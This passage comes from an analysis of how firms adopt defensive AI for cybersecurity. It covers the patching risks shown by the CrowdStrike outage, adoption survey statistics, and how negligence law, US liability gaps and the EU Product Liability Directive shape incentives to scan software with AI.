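Automatic patching installs updates as soon as they arrive, without waiting for approval. This would remove much of the delay, but firms have a strong reason to be wary of it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its own software and crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued CrowdStrike, claiming more than $500 million in losses, according to ASIS International. Any firm that lets a supplier change its systems automatically takes a similar risk, even though CrowdStrike's update was not a repair for a vulnerability. Defensive AI that can change live systems adds to that risk.

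In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, computer trespass, and a narrowed claim of fraud. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have detected the error by testing the update on one computer, according to the judge's summary quoted in The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the judge to reject Delta's case or limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars". The companies' contract limits liability and excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

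If the lawyer is right, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. A supplier with that protection has less reason to test its updates, although it may still fear for its reputation. Its customers, who would bear nearly all of the loss, have more reason to test updates before installing them. Contract limits on damages can slow patching across the economy, because thousands of customers each repeat checks that the supplier could have done once. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, which Delta alleges. Some customers may also recover more than their contracts suggest. United Airlines' cyber insurer, which is refusing to pay for United's losses in the same outage, says that third parties have already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

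Firms can get much of the speed of automatic patching with less of the risk. Modasiya suggests installing some patches everywhere at once and trying others on a small group of machines first, depending on how much risk each patch removes and how much damage it could do. If a bad patch crashes the first 1% of a firm's laptops, the firm can stop before the patch reaches the rest. A firm with only one payment server can't install a patch on it in stages, so the systems whose failure would cost most are likely to be the last to get automatic patches.

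### Firms that write their own patches

An operator may also find that there is no patch to install. Jason Rader, security chief of the technology supplier Insight Enterprises, expects firms to respond by using AI to write their own patches, especially for open-source software. *Why Companies May Start Using AI To Build Their Own Security Patches* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as saying that when an open-source flaw has no fix, "nobody's on the line specifically to rescue you". This is one executive's forecast, made in December 2026 without figures on how many firms already write their own patches.

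Under this idea, a firm that gains from the repair would make it, which should help with flaws that volunteers have no time to fix. But the firm would need programmers to review and test each patch, as Rader acknowledges, and would have to check that its changes still worked whenever a new version of the library came out. If 1,000 firms each spent $3,000 on the same repair, they would spend $3 million on work that one of them could have done for everyone. Sending the patch to the maintainers would avoid the repetition but would give them one more thing to review. Large software companies are the most likely to manage this work. The dental clinic couldn't do it, because it has neither programmers nor its supplier's source code.

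### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic at first let only the Glasswing partners use its most capable models for security work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that companies with an Enterprise plan could scan their own code with Mythos 5, and that other security companies would build the model into their products. Customers receive a list of flaws or suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions directly, which makes it harder for criminals to get exploits from it. A person still has to approve every patch. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, which pay for AI use but not for maintainers' time.

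Starting with the makers of widely used software made economic sense, because one fix can protect all of their customers. Makers outside the programme had to search for flaws with weaker models, but the disadvantage may have been modest. Firms using Claude Security made the 2,100 repairs with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, and Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Small operators lost even less from exclusion, because they depend on their suppliers for patches anyway.

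Restricting access gives defenders a head start only until attackers have similar models. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber capability, according to Poireault's article on the Moody's report. The gap used to be six to ten months. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw today and releases a patch in two weeks. If operators take a median of 107 days to install it, half of them will still be unprotected four months from now, when attackers may be able to download a model that can find the same flaw.

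## Which firms have adopted AI for defence so far?

A head start for defenders helps only the firms that use AI security tools. Estimates of how many firms used them in 2025 and 2026 range from about 2% of firms in Italy to 77% of organisations in a World Economic Forum survey. Both figures could be right, because the respondents worked at very different organisations and counted different things as use.

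### Official statistics

Statistics offices across the European Union ask firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI and, if so, what for. One possible answer is the security of the firm's information and communication technology (ICT). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* gives the example of machine learning that detects and prevents attacks. The offices often publish the answers as a share of the firms that use AI, which makes defensive AI look more common than it is. The last column of the table gives the share of all firms.

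The Italian figures come from Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2025), the Austrian ones from Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026) and the Irish ones from CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish row is less certain because the CSO labels the category "ICT services".

| Firms | Use AI | Share of AI users that use it for ICT security | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2021 | 8% | 24% | 2% |
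| Italy, 2025 | 16% | 12% | 2% |
| Austria, 2025 | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Ireland, 2025 | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| Italy, 2025, 250 or more employees | 53% | 44% | 23% |

The lower shares of AI users in Italy and Austria don't show that firms have given up defensive AI since 2021, because security users may now be a smaller part of a much larger group. Many firms have only recently started using AI, often to read and write text. In Ireland, the CSO reported that 2% of all firms used AI for ICT security in 2021, so the share has more than doubled if the new label means the same thing.

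The share of firms using AI for defence varies between countries partly because overall AI use varies. According to Statistik Austria, 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. Even if every Romanian firm with AI used it for defence, Romania's share would only match Austria's.

Firm size makes a bigger difference. Istat's figures imply that about 1.6% of Italian firms with fewer than 250 employees use AI for security, compared with 23% of larger ones. The larger firms were more than three times as likely to use AI, and among firms that used it, the larger ones were about four times as likely to use it for security. An earlier survey by Spain's statistics office, INE, shows the same pattern. Among Spanish firms that used AI, 17% of small ones, 29% of medium ones and 45% of large ones used it for security.

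These statistics probably capture older tools better than the newest ones. In Italy, using AI for security was most closely associated with machine learning, the usual technique for detecting unusual network traffic, while using it for marketing and administration was associated with generative AI and text analysis. The Austrian fieldwork ended in July 2025, well before language models became good at finding security flaws.

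The UK government's survey of 2,112 businesses, including some with fewer than ten employees, found that 21% of businesses and 45% of large businesses had adopted AI tools of any kind. The survey had no direct question about defensive AI, but in follow-up interviews most organisations said they did not use AI for cyber defence. One small firm wanted AI security products to have the equivalent of an accountant's qualification before it would give one access to its spreadsheets.

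### Why industry surveys report more

KPMG's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) gives detailed results from its October 2025 survey of 310 American security leaders. AI was "fully integrated" into security at 24% of their organisations and partly implemented in specific areas at another 53%. Only 6% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, whereas Istat classes firms with 250 or more employees as large.

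KPMG's two shares add up to 77%, the same as the World Economic Forum's figure, but the match is probably a coincidence because the figures come from separate surveys. The Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026) notes that larger companies report more use of AI, while smaller organisations, governments and charities lag because they lack money, skills or good data. An average across all these groups depends heavily on how many large companies answered.

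The wording of the question also affects the results. A security chief whose firm has a spam filter based on machine learning can truthfully say the firm uses AI in cyber security. An office manager with the same filter might say no, and office managers were the most common respondents at small businesses in the UK government's survey. In that survey, 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, which often relies on machine learning. The wording may therefore make the official figures too low, just as it makes the industry figures too high.

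Two British results are especially hard to reconcile. Data Centre Solutions' *UK businesses lag in AI-driven cybersecurity amid rising threats* describes a survey of 500 business leaders in which 69% said they used AI in their approach to security. That is more than three times the share of British businesses that told the government they had adopted any AI tool. Even surveying only large businesses would not explain the whole difference, so the two groups of respondents must also have counted different things as AI, or the survey of business leaders must have favoured firms that use it.

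Some of the organisations behind these surveys sell security services. KPMG's report ends by describing how KPMG can help, and IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* advises businesses to invest in AI-powered security, which IBM sells. The direction in which this would bias the numbers is unclear, because a high figure like 77% can help a seller by convincing customers that their rivals already use AI, while a low one like "only 24%" can help by convincing them that they have a lot left to do.

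Geller (2026), in *Businesses expand AI’s cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows*, reports a lower figure from another KPMG survey, the third-quarter 2026 edition of its AI series. Just 8% of organisations still experimenting with AI deployed AI-assisted cyber defence, and more established users were more likely to deploy advanced AI defences. These were probably not small firms, judging by the previous edition, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). It covered 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories and put planned AI spending at $188 million over the next 12 months, apparently an average per organisation.

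The 8% figure suggests that firms learn to use AI elsewhere before they trust it with defence. This is plausible because a firm that already uses AI has probably organised its data and hired people who understand the technology. But the result could be partly circular if KPMG classed firms as experimenting because they had deployed little AI of any kind.

### Buying, running and acting

Most of these surveys measure whether a firm runs a tool or has merely bought one. They provide very little evidence on whether anyone acts on what the tool reports.

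| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, October 2025 | 310 security leaders at large US organisations | Spending over 11% of the security budget on AI | 70% | Buying |
| Data Centre Solutions | 500 UK business leaders | Using AI in their approach to security | 69% | Buying or running |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Organisations of various sizes and kinds | Using AI in cyber security | 77% | Buying or running |
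| Istat, 2025 | Italian firms with 10 or more employees | Using AI for ICT security | 2% | Running |
| Geller, on KPMG's third quarter of 2026 | Organisations experimenting with AI | Deploying AI-assisted cyber defence | 8% | Running |
| KPMG, October 2025 | 310 security leaders at large US organisations | AI partly implemented in security | 53% | Running |
| KPMG, October 2025 | 310 security leaders at large US organisations | AI fully integrated into security | 24% | Running, perhaps acting |

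The budget figure may overstate even purchases of AI for defence, because "AI-related initiatives" could include protecting the firm's own chatbots. The figure for full integration comes closest to measuring the last step, but KPMG's answer option, "fully integrated across the organization", describes how widely a firm uses AI rather than what happens after an alert. The organisation that ignored CISA's simulated attack could have chosen that option if its detection tools had used AI.

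KPMG also asked how organisations manage vulnerabilities, the area where acting matters most. Only 14% described their approach as advanced, meaning they could anticipate threats as well as react to them. The leaders surveyed blamed complicated computer systems and security tools that don't work together. More than two-thirds of the organisations surveyed spend over a tenth of their security budget on AI, so spending alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a firm's approach advanced.

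### Defensive AI that comes with a provider

A firm may have defensive AI without knowing it. If a dental clinic pays a contractor to look after its computers, the contractor chooses the security tools, and the owner might never ask whether the tools use AI. Firms like this would answer "no" in the official surveys.

The UK government found that 44% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees) had an external security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. The share was 64% for small businesses, 70% for medium and 42% for large. If half of the providers to small businesses used AI to monitor their clients' networks, about a third of small businesses would get defensive AI this way. No survey described here measures the real proportion.

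Providers can also carry out the last step of adoption. A medium-sized construction firm told the government's interviewers that its provider had begun a service to search for vulnerabilities and "will fix them". Others valued having someone monitor their systems and respond outside working hours.

Sharing a provider reduces the set-up cost that can stop a small firm from adopting better tools. Once its risk had tripled, Firm B would gain about $54,000 from spending on these tools, before set-up costs, so it would not invest if setting them up cost $60,000. A provider with 50 such clients might spread $50,000 of that cost among them, so that each paid $1,000 for its share and $10,000 for work on its own systems. Firm B would then have a net gain of about $43,000.

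The provider has its own reason to use AI. If clients pay a fixed monthly fee, the provider keeps whatever it saves on analysts' time. But it bears little of the loss from a client's breach, so it may choose tools that save labour over tools that prevent the most harm. Small clients are unlikely to notice, since only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers.

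Cloud services may spread defensive AI in a similar way. Istat counts security software among "advanced" cloud services, and 68% of Italian firms with fewer than 250 employees bought intermediate or advanced services in 2025, compared with 87% of larger firms. That gap is much smaller than the one for AI in security. Many of these firms bought only accounting or customer-management software, so 68% is an upper limit on the share that could have got defensive AI this way. But it shows that small firms readily adopt technology that a supplier runs for them.

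### Four predictions

Large firms have more to lose and can spread fixed costs more widely, so they should adopt first. The official statistics clearly support this, although they exaggerate the difference because they miss adoption through providers. Among very large companies the pattern reverses. In KPMG's survey, 82% of organisations with revenue below $10 billion had fully or partially implemented AI, against 79% of those between $10 billion and $29.9 billion and 65% of those between $30 billion and $50 billion. The shares with full integration were 29%, 16% and 21% respectively. In the highest-revenue group, 31% were still experimenting or running pilots, perhaps because a company with more systems has more to test before it relies on a new tool.

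The same prediction implies that regulated firms should be early adopters, but the data are inconclusive. Among Italian firms with AI, 38% of telecoms companies and 28% of energy suppliers used it for security, compared with 12% overall. Both industries are heavily regulated, but telecoms companies also employ many technical staff, and an attack on an energy supplier can be very costly, so they might have adopted early without any rules. In KPMG's survey, 33% of consumer and retail companies reported full integration, which was above the average, though banks face stricter security rules. Only about 65 consumer and retail companies were surveyed, so chance could account for much of their lead.

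It is also unknown whether software makers adopt AI for defence before operators do. Finding flaws early saves makers labour, and technology firms use more AI in general. Statistik Austria found that 80% of firms in the ICT sector used it, compared with 30% of all firms. But that sector includes operators such as telecoms companies, and none of these surveys asked makers whether they use AI to search their products for flaws before selling them. The customers who repaired 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security had their own source code, but they could be software companies or operators, such as a bank with its own app.

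The evidence weakly supports the prediction that firms adopt labour-saving uses of AI before uses that only prevent losses. The best evidence is still IBM's finding that far more breached organisations use AI agents to detect threats than to manage vulnerabilities. *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) says that half of the organisations used agents to hunt for threats and that fewer than one in five of "those organisations" used them on vulnerabilities. If "those organisations" means the half that hunted for threats with agents, the gap is wider than it first appears, because fewer than 10% of all the breached organisations used agents on vulnerabilities.

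Companies also tend to describe their successes in hours saved. In the Forum's case studies, IBM's system for detecting and responding to threats automated more than 850 hours of analysts' work a month, according to IT-Online, which is roughly the work of five full-time people. SmartCitiesWorld's *How AI can give defenders a competitive advantage* reports that Accenture cut the time for a security analysis from 15 minutes to under one minute across more than 100,000 internet-facing sites. The project presumably also helped prevent losses, but time saved was the benefit Accenture could measure. Firms chose these examples for publication, so the examples are better evidence of what firms like to report than of what they adopted first.

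Some results point the other way. The security leaders KPMG surveyed expected AI to help most with fraud prevention (57%) and predicting threats (56%), both of which prevent losses. The return on fraud prevention is easier to prove, however, because a bank can count the fraudulent payments it stops. Among large Italian firms, security was the most common use of AI, ahead of administration and marketing, even though its return is hard to prove. A proper test would need the dates on which the same firms adopted each use.

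The last prediction is that spending jumps after visible incidents. Among breached organisations, 85% told IBM only that they planned to spend more. TechCentral.ie notes that the money was for "security tools and governance", so some of it may go on rules for staff who use AI. British firms' actions were mixed. Interviewees told the UK government that attacks in the news had made security a higher priority at their organisations, but the share of businesses that trained staff stayed at 19%. The share of large businesses with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, rose from 21% to 35% in a year. Over the same period, the share of small businesses that did a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%.

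Firms' own incidents may often be too minor to change their budgets. The median cost British businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the survey counted attempts such as fraudulent emails. After an incident, 61% acted to prevent another, most often by training staff or making other changes involving people. None of these surveys compares a firm's spending on defensive AI before and after an attack, so they do not yet show whether incidents cause the predicted jump.

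## Would legal liability lead more firms to adopt defensive AI?

Even a serious breach may not change how a firm behaves if its customers bear most of the harm. Legal liability makes the firm pay for some of that harm. In the Gordon–Loeb model, this raises L, the firm's loss from a breach, so the firm has a reason to spend more on security.

Courts use two main rules to decide whether a firm must pay for harm it causes. Under strict liability it pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Strict liability leaves the firm to judge which precautions are worth their cost, but negligence requires the court to judge this too.

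### The Hand formula

The best-known test for negligence comes from a case about the Anna C, a barge that broke loose with other barges in New York Harbor in January 1944. It hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had been away for 21 hours.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would follow, and the burden B of taking precautions. An owner who takes no precautions is liable if

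B < PL

The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Similarly, an operator that ignored a patch could recover only part of its loss from the software maker.

Suppose the company that sells software to dental clinics has a 3% yearly chance of a breach that would cost clinics and patients $2 million. Scanning its code with AI and fixing the results would cut the chance to 1%, preventing $40,000 of expected harm a year. The company would be negligent if it skipped this work at a yearly cost of $30,000, but not at $50,000. (Hand's own wording compares B with the whole risk, here $60,000, so it would require the work even at $50,000. Economists compare B with the reduction in risk instead.) If attacks became twice as common, the same work would prevent $80,000 of expected harm, and the company would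 be negligent to skip it at either price. AI can therefore make a failure to scan negligent by lowering the cost of scanning or by helping attackers.

A clear standard of care can work even if courts make firms pay for only part of the harm. In the table, a breach at Firm A would again cost others $5 million, and a breach at Firm B would cost them $3 million.

| Rule | Firm A's spending | Firm B's spending |
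|---|---|---|
| No liability | $432,000 | $0 |
| Pays a fifth of others' losses, however careful it was | $493,000 | $0 |
| Pays a fifth of others' losses, but only if it spent less than is best for everyone | $694,000 | $83,000 |
| Pays all of others' losses, however careful it was | $694,000 | $83,000 |

Firm A avoids all liability if it meets the standard. Its expected cost is then $1,142,000, compared with at least $1,186,000 if it falls short and has to pay a fifth of others' losses. Making it pay an eighth of those losses would be just enough to give it a reason to meet the standard. But this works only if courts set the standard at the right level and firms know what it is.

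### When would failing to scan be negligent?

A firm that doesn't scan its code with AI might defend itself by saying that hardly any other firms do. In an earlier opinion, *The Tj Hooper*, the same judge, Hand (1932), rejected a similar defence. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio weather forecasts would have warned their crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. The court still held the two tugs unseaworthy, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

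Hand gave several reasons that also bear on AI. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if someone maintained it, and the crew's only way to learn of some dangers. Some tugs already had one, so the court did not have to fault the whole trade for lacking them. There was also unusually good evidence that a radio would have prevented the loss. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast, and the master of one of the two tugs testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the later forecast.

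AI scanning already meets some of these conditions for software makers. Anyone can buy access to capable models, and some makers use them. Their reliability is more doubtful, because the share of false reports varied widely among Project Glasswing's findings. The staff time needed to check and fix what a scan finds may also cost much more than the scan itself, and a court should count both costs.

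Proving that a scan would have prevented the breach may be easier than it seems. An expert could run a model on the old version of the program and see whether it finds the flaw. The expert would have to use a model that the maker could have obtained at the time, because a newer one might have learned about the flaw from reports of the breach. The expert would also have to run the model several times, because its output varies.

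For these reasons, failure to scan is likely to become negligent first for large makers of widely used software, which have the source code and the engineers to fix what a scan finds. The dental clinic has neither, so it would be much harder to fault. A maker that bought a scanner but never ran it would have a weak defense. The two tugs similarly had radios on board, which belonged to the crews, but the radios were not working.

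Lawyers have begun to predict cases of this kind. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, expect claimants to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what counts as "reasonable" security. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce stated in July that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI, according to Frank and Costa (2026), in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape*. Both are opinions about how courts will apply existing principles, not rulings on security tools.

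The effect of liability may depend largely on whether courts treat software makers like manufacturers or like professionals. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution*, a law firm's guide for designers, explains that courts can judge a manufacturer by what was feasible, even if its whole industry did nothing, but judge architects and engineers by what their peers do. If courts judged software makers by what their peers do, AI scanning would become compulsory only after many of them had adopted it voluntarily, so the law would do little to encourage early adoption.

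### The liability gap in American law

The liability gap is the part of the harm from a breach that the responsible firm does not legally have to pay for. Several U.S. legal rules contribute to it.

Contracts are the most direct limit on software makers' liability. Software licences usually cap what the maker must pay, often at the price of the software, and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta has such limits. Customers may not have noticed them. Baird Holm's *AI Cyber Threats Continue to Evolve and Increase* advises companies to learn what these clauses say.

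The economic loss rule affects people whether or not they have a contract with the maker. In many states, it stops them from recovering purely financial losses in a negligence case unless there was also an injury or property damage. Most losses from a breach are purely financial. There are exceptions, and in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue over financial losses after thieves stole their records from a medical centre.

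Claimants must also prove that they suffered an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages. Courts have applied the same reasoning to stolen records that nobody has yet misused. Even a victim of fraud has to show which breach caused it, which is difficult if their details have leaked from five companies.

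Suppose a breach at Firm A costs others $5 million. Contracts exclude liability for $2 million of this, and the economic loss rule excludes another $1 million. The remaining $2 million falls on individuals, who can prove only half of it. Firm A then pays $1 million, a fifth of the harm, and others bear the other $4 million. In the earlier table, strict liability for a fifth of the harm raised Firm A's spending by only $61,000.

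Some firms are also too poor to pay full damages. If Firm B is worth only $2 million and would lose $1 million directly in a breach, others can recover at most $1 million of their $3 million in losses. Strict liability would not lead Firm B to buy protection, because the first dollar it spent would reduce its expected losses by exactly one dollar. If AI doubled α, Firm B would spend about $41,000 under strict liability. Better tools and liability together could therefore lead a small firm to invest when neither would alone. A clear negligence standard would lead Firm B to invest even with the old tools, because it would rather spend $83,000 than take a 10% chance of losing everything.

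The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed to close part of this gap by working with Congress on legislation "establishing liability for software products and services" (quoted in Friedman, 2023, *Industry awaits details on software liability legislation under Biden national cyber strategy*). The law would have stopped software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting those that followed secure development practices. This resembles the third row of the table, in which a firm can escape liability by meeting a standard.

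Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office. The Trump administration's strategy of March 2026 does not mention new liability for American companies and emphasises deterring attackers and simplifying regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) lists faster use of AI security tools on federal networks among the strategy's aims. The government therefore wants to use defensive AI itself but has dropped the plan to hold software makers liable for insecure products.

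Another proposal would make AI developers liable. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Liability might lead developers to guard their models better, but it would give other firms no additional reason to defend themselves, and would give them less reason if developers compensated them for attacks.

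### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further on software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which now include software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the Austrian draft law covers programs both on a customer's device and in the cloud. The draft also prevents makers from excluding or limiting their liability in advance, so the usual licence terms would not protect them.

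A product is defective if it lacks the safety, including security against attack, that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability continues after the sale for as long as the maker controls the product, for example through updates. A maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates, according to the law firm Covington (2025). This gives makers a reason to keep scanning products they have already sold, since better AI models may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

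The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

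Makers still have one defence that AI could weaken. In most countries, they can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A flaw that human experts missed for 20 years might once have met that test, but it no longer does if a model on general sale can find it in an afternoon. The position is less clear for models with restricted access. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the old rules, that the knowledge must have been accessible, so a maker outside Project Glasswing could argue that it was not expected to know what Claude Mythos could find.

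The Directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain types of harm.

| Harm after an attacker exploits a flaw | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A hacked medical device injures a patient | Yes |
| An attacker wipes a family's photos | Yes |
| A thief copies a patient's dental records | Not for the loss of privacy alone, but possibly for medically recognised psychological harm |
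| A clinic closes for a week and loses income | No |
| An attacker destroys a clinic's business records | No |

The €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies, so small losses can now add up. If an attacker wiped 100,000 home storage devices and each owner lost €200, the maker could owe €20 million. Consumers can combine their claims, although the procedures vary by country. Austria requires at least 50 people and Czechia at least 10.

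Businesses have to rely on contracts or national laws about fault to recover their losses. Recital 9 of the European Union's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) leaves such claims in place, but a maker may be able to limit them by contract. Treating businesses and consumers differently makes some sense, since a large company can negotiate its terms and test what it buys, while a consumer usually can't. But a dental clinic is not much better able to do this than its patients are. Much of the damage from the Exchange and NotPetya attacks also fell on organisations, so the Directive would not shift many of the largest losses to makers.

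The Directive is therefore likely to encourage AI scanning most among makers of medical devices, cars and connected household products. It encourages makers of business software less, even though a flaw in their software can stop thousands of firms from working.

Some countries will miss the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia have adopted their laws. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Wolf Theiss reports that a Czech bill has been before parliament since September. In late November, Austria's and Bulgaria's drafts had not reached parliament, Poland was still consulting on its proposal, and Romania had not adopted its draft ordinance. Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden had published bills by August.

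The Directive binds governments rather than companies, so delays in passing national laws matter. Until Austria acts, for example, an injured Austrian would have to sue under the older law. Bulgaria's draft, however, would apply the new rules retroactively to products sold after 8 December. Delay is unlikely to change the result much in the long run, because member states can't make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and a maker that sells across Europe has to prepare for the countries that have already adopted them.

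Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. This could give makers a reason to delay major upgrades to old products, which may be the ones that most need them.

### Operators and their directors

The firms that run software face different claims. American breach lawsuits often rest on the old duty of someone who looks after another person's property. An article from EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, traces this duty to *Claflin v. Meyer*. In that New York case, a warehouse owner was liable for a theft only if the owner had taken less care of the goods than a prudent person would take of their own. A firm can likewise suffer a breach without being negligent.

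In some cases, California no longer requires consumers to prove how much they lost. Simon and colleagues explain that consumers can claim $100 to $750 each if a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes their unencrypted personal information. A breach affecting 100,000 Californians could therefore cost a business $10 million to $75 million. Even the $100 minimum is more than 20 times what Equifax's settlements came to per person. But the cheapest way to avoid these claims may be to encrypt the records, so the law does not necessarily encourage businesses to adopt AI.

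In Europe, data-protection law requires "appropriate" security measures. According to Skadden's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), regulators are likely to ask whether firms have updated their testing and repairs, including by using new AI tools. Simon and colleagues go further, writing that patching in weeks rather than minutes is unlikely to meet regulators' expectations. The Hand formula doesn't support such a general rule, because the risk of an outage can justify a couple of weeks of testing for most flaws. Waiting that long to patch a flaw that criminals are already using would be much harder to defend.

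Under the EU's NIS2 rules for essential and important organisations, managers can also be personally liable for failures in handling cyber risk. This could counteract managers' tendency to put their own safety before the firm's, because neglecting security would endanger both. But it could also lead them to buy a well-known AI tool mainly to show that they had done something.

Directors of American companies face much less risk. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders generally have to show that directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or knowingly ignored warning signs. A Delaware court dismissed a suit against SolarWinds' directors in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. This standard encourages boards to ask for security reports, but not to ask whether a better tool would have prevented a breach.

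### Do safe harbours reward AI or older practice?

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal liability if it met a stated security standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives firms a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Texas passed a narrower law in 2025 that protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees only from exemplary damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment. To qualify, a business with fewer than 20 employees needs measures such as password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more has to follow a full framework.

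Safe harbours make the standard of care clearer, but they can reduce protection. Suppose Firm A is liable for all harm to others unless it meets a safe harbour that costs $500,000. It will spend exactly $500,000, because anything more would mostly benefit others. Without the safe harbour, it would spend $694,000. A safe harbour set too low can therefore remove a firm's reason to buy an AI tool that would be worthwhile for everyone.

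This could happen under the Texas rules for the smallest firms, where an owner who pays for AI monitoring gets no more legal protection than one who sets password rules and trains the staff. Ohio's law is more flexible, because the programme a firm needs depends partly on the cost and availability of security tools. As AI scanning gets cheaper, a claimant could argue that a large software maker's programme is inadequate without it. Firms must also adapt within a year when their chosen framework changes.

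Frameworks of this kind mostly describe results, such as detecting intrusions, rather than particular tools, so a firm can usually comply without AI. According to Covington's advice on advanced AI, NIST has published a preliminary draft on applying its framework to AI, including AI for defence. Ohio's one-year rule could encourage adoption if NIST builds this material into the framework, but the material may have little legal effect if it remains a voluntary supplement.

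The value of a safe harbour also depends on the liability it removes. The liability gap already protects many firms, and exemplary damages are unusual, so the Texas law offers most small businesses little worth paying for. Comparing Ohio firms with similar ones in neighbouring states would give better evidence than the theory, and Ohio's law has been in force long enough to do this, since late 2018.

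### When a scan becomes evidence

Liability can also discourage firms from scanning for flaws. A scan produces a dated list of what it finds. After a breach, a claimant can use the list to show that the firm knew about a flaw and left it unfixed, whereas a firm that never scanned can say it didn't know.

Suppose a program has 300 flaws that contribute equally to a 6% yearly chance of a breach, which would cost others $5 million. Claimants have a 10% chance of winning full compensation if the maker did not know about the flaw that caused the breach, and a 50% chance if it did.

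| Maker's choice | Chance of a breach | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't scan | 6% | $30,000 |
| Scans and fixes 100 flaws | 4% | $100,000 |
| Scans and fixes 240 flaws | 1.2% | $30,000 |
| Scans and fixes 280 flaws | 0.4% | $10,000 |

Fixing 100 flaws makes everyone safer but more than triples the damages the maker can expect to pay. Its expected damages fall only if it fixes more than 80% of the flaws it finds. Avoiding its own losses from a breach might not justify the scan either. If a breach would also cost the maker $2 million directly, scanning and fixing 100 flaws would raise its total expected cost from $150,000 to $180,000, excluding the cost of the scan and repairs.

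The problem is worst for firms that can find flaws much faster than they can fix them, and AI is likely to put more firms in that position. Contract limits on liability could make it worse, because they may not cover gross negligence. Ignoring a known serious flaw is much stronger evidence of gross negligence than failing to notice it, so a maker could lose its contractual protection because it ran a scan.

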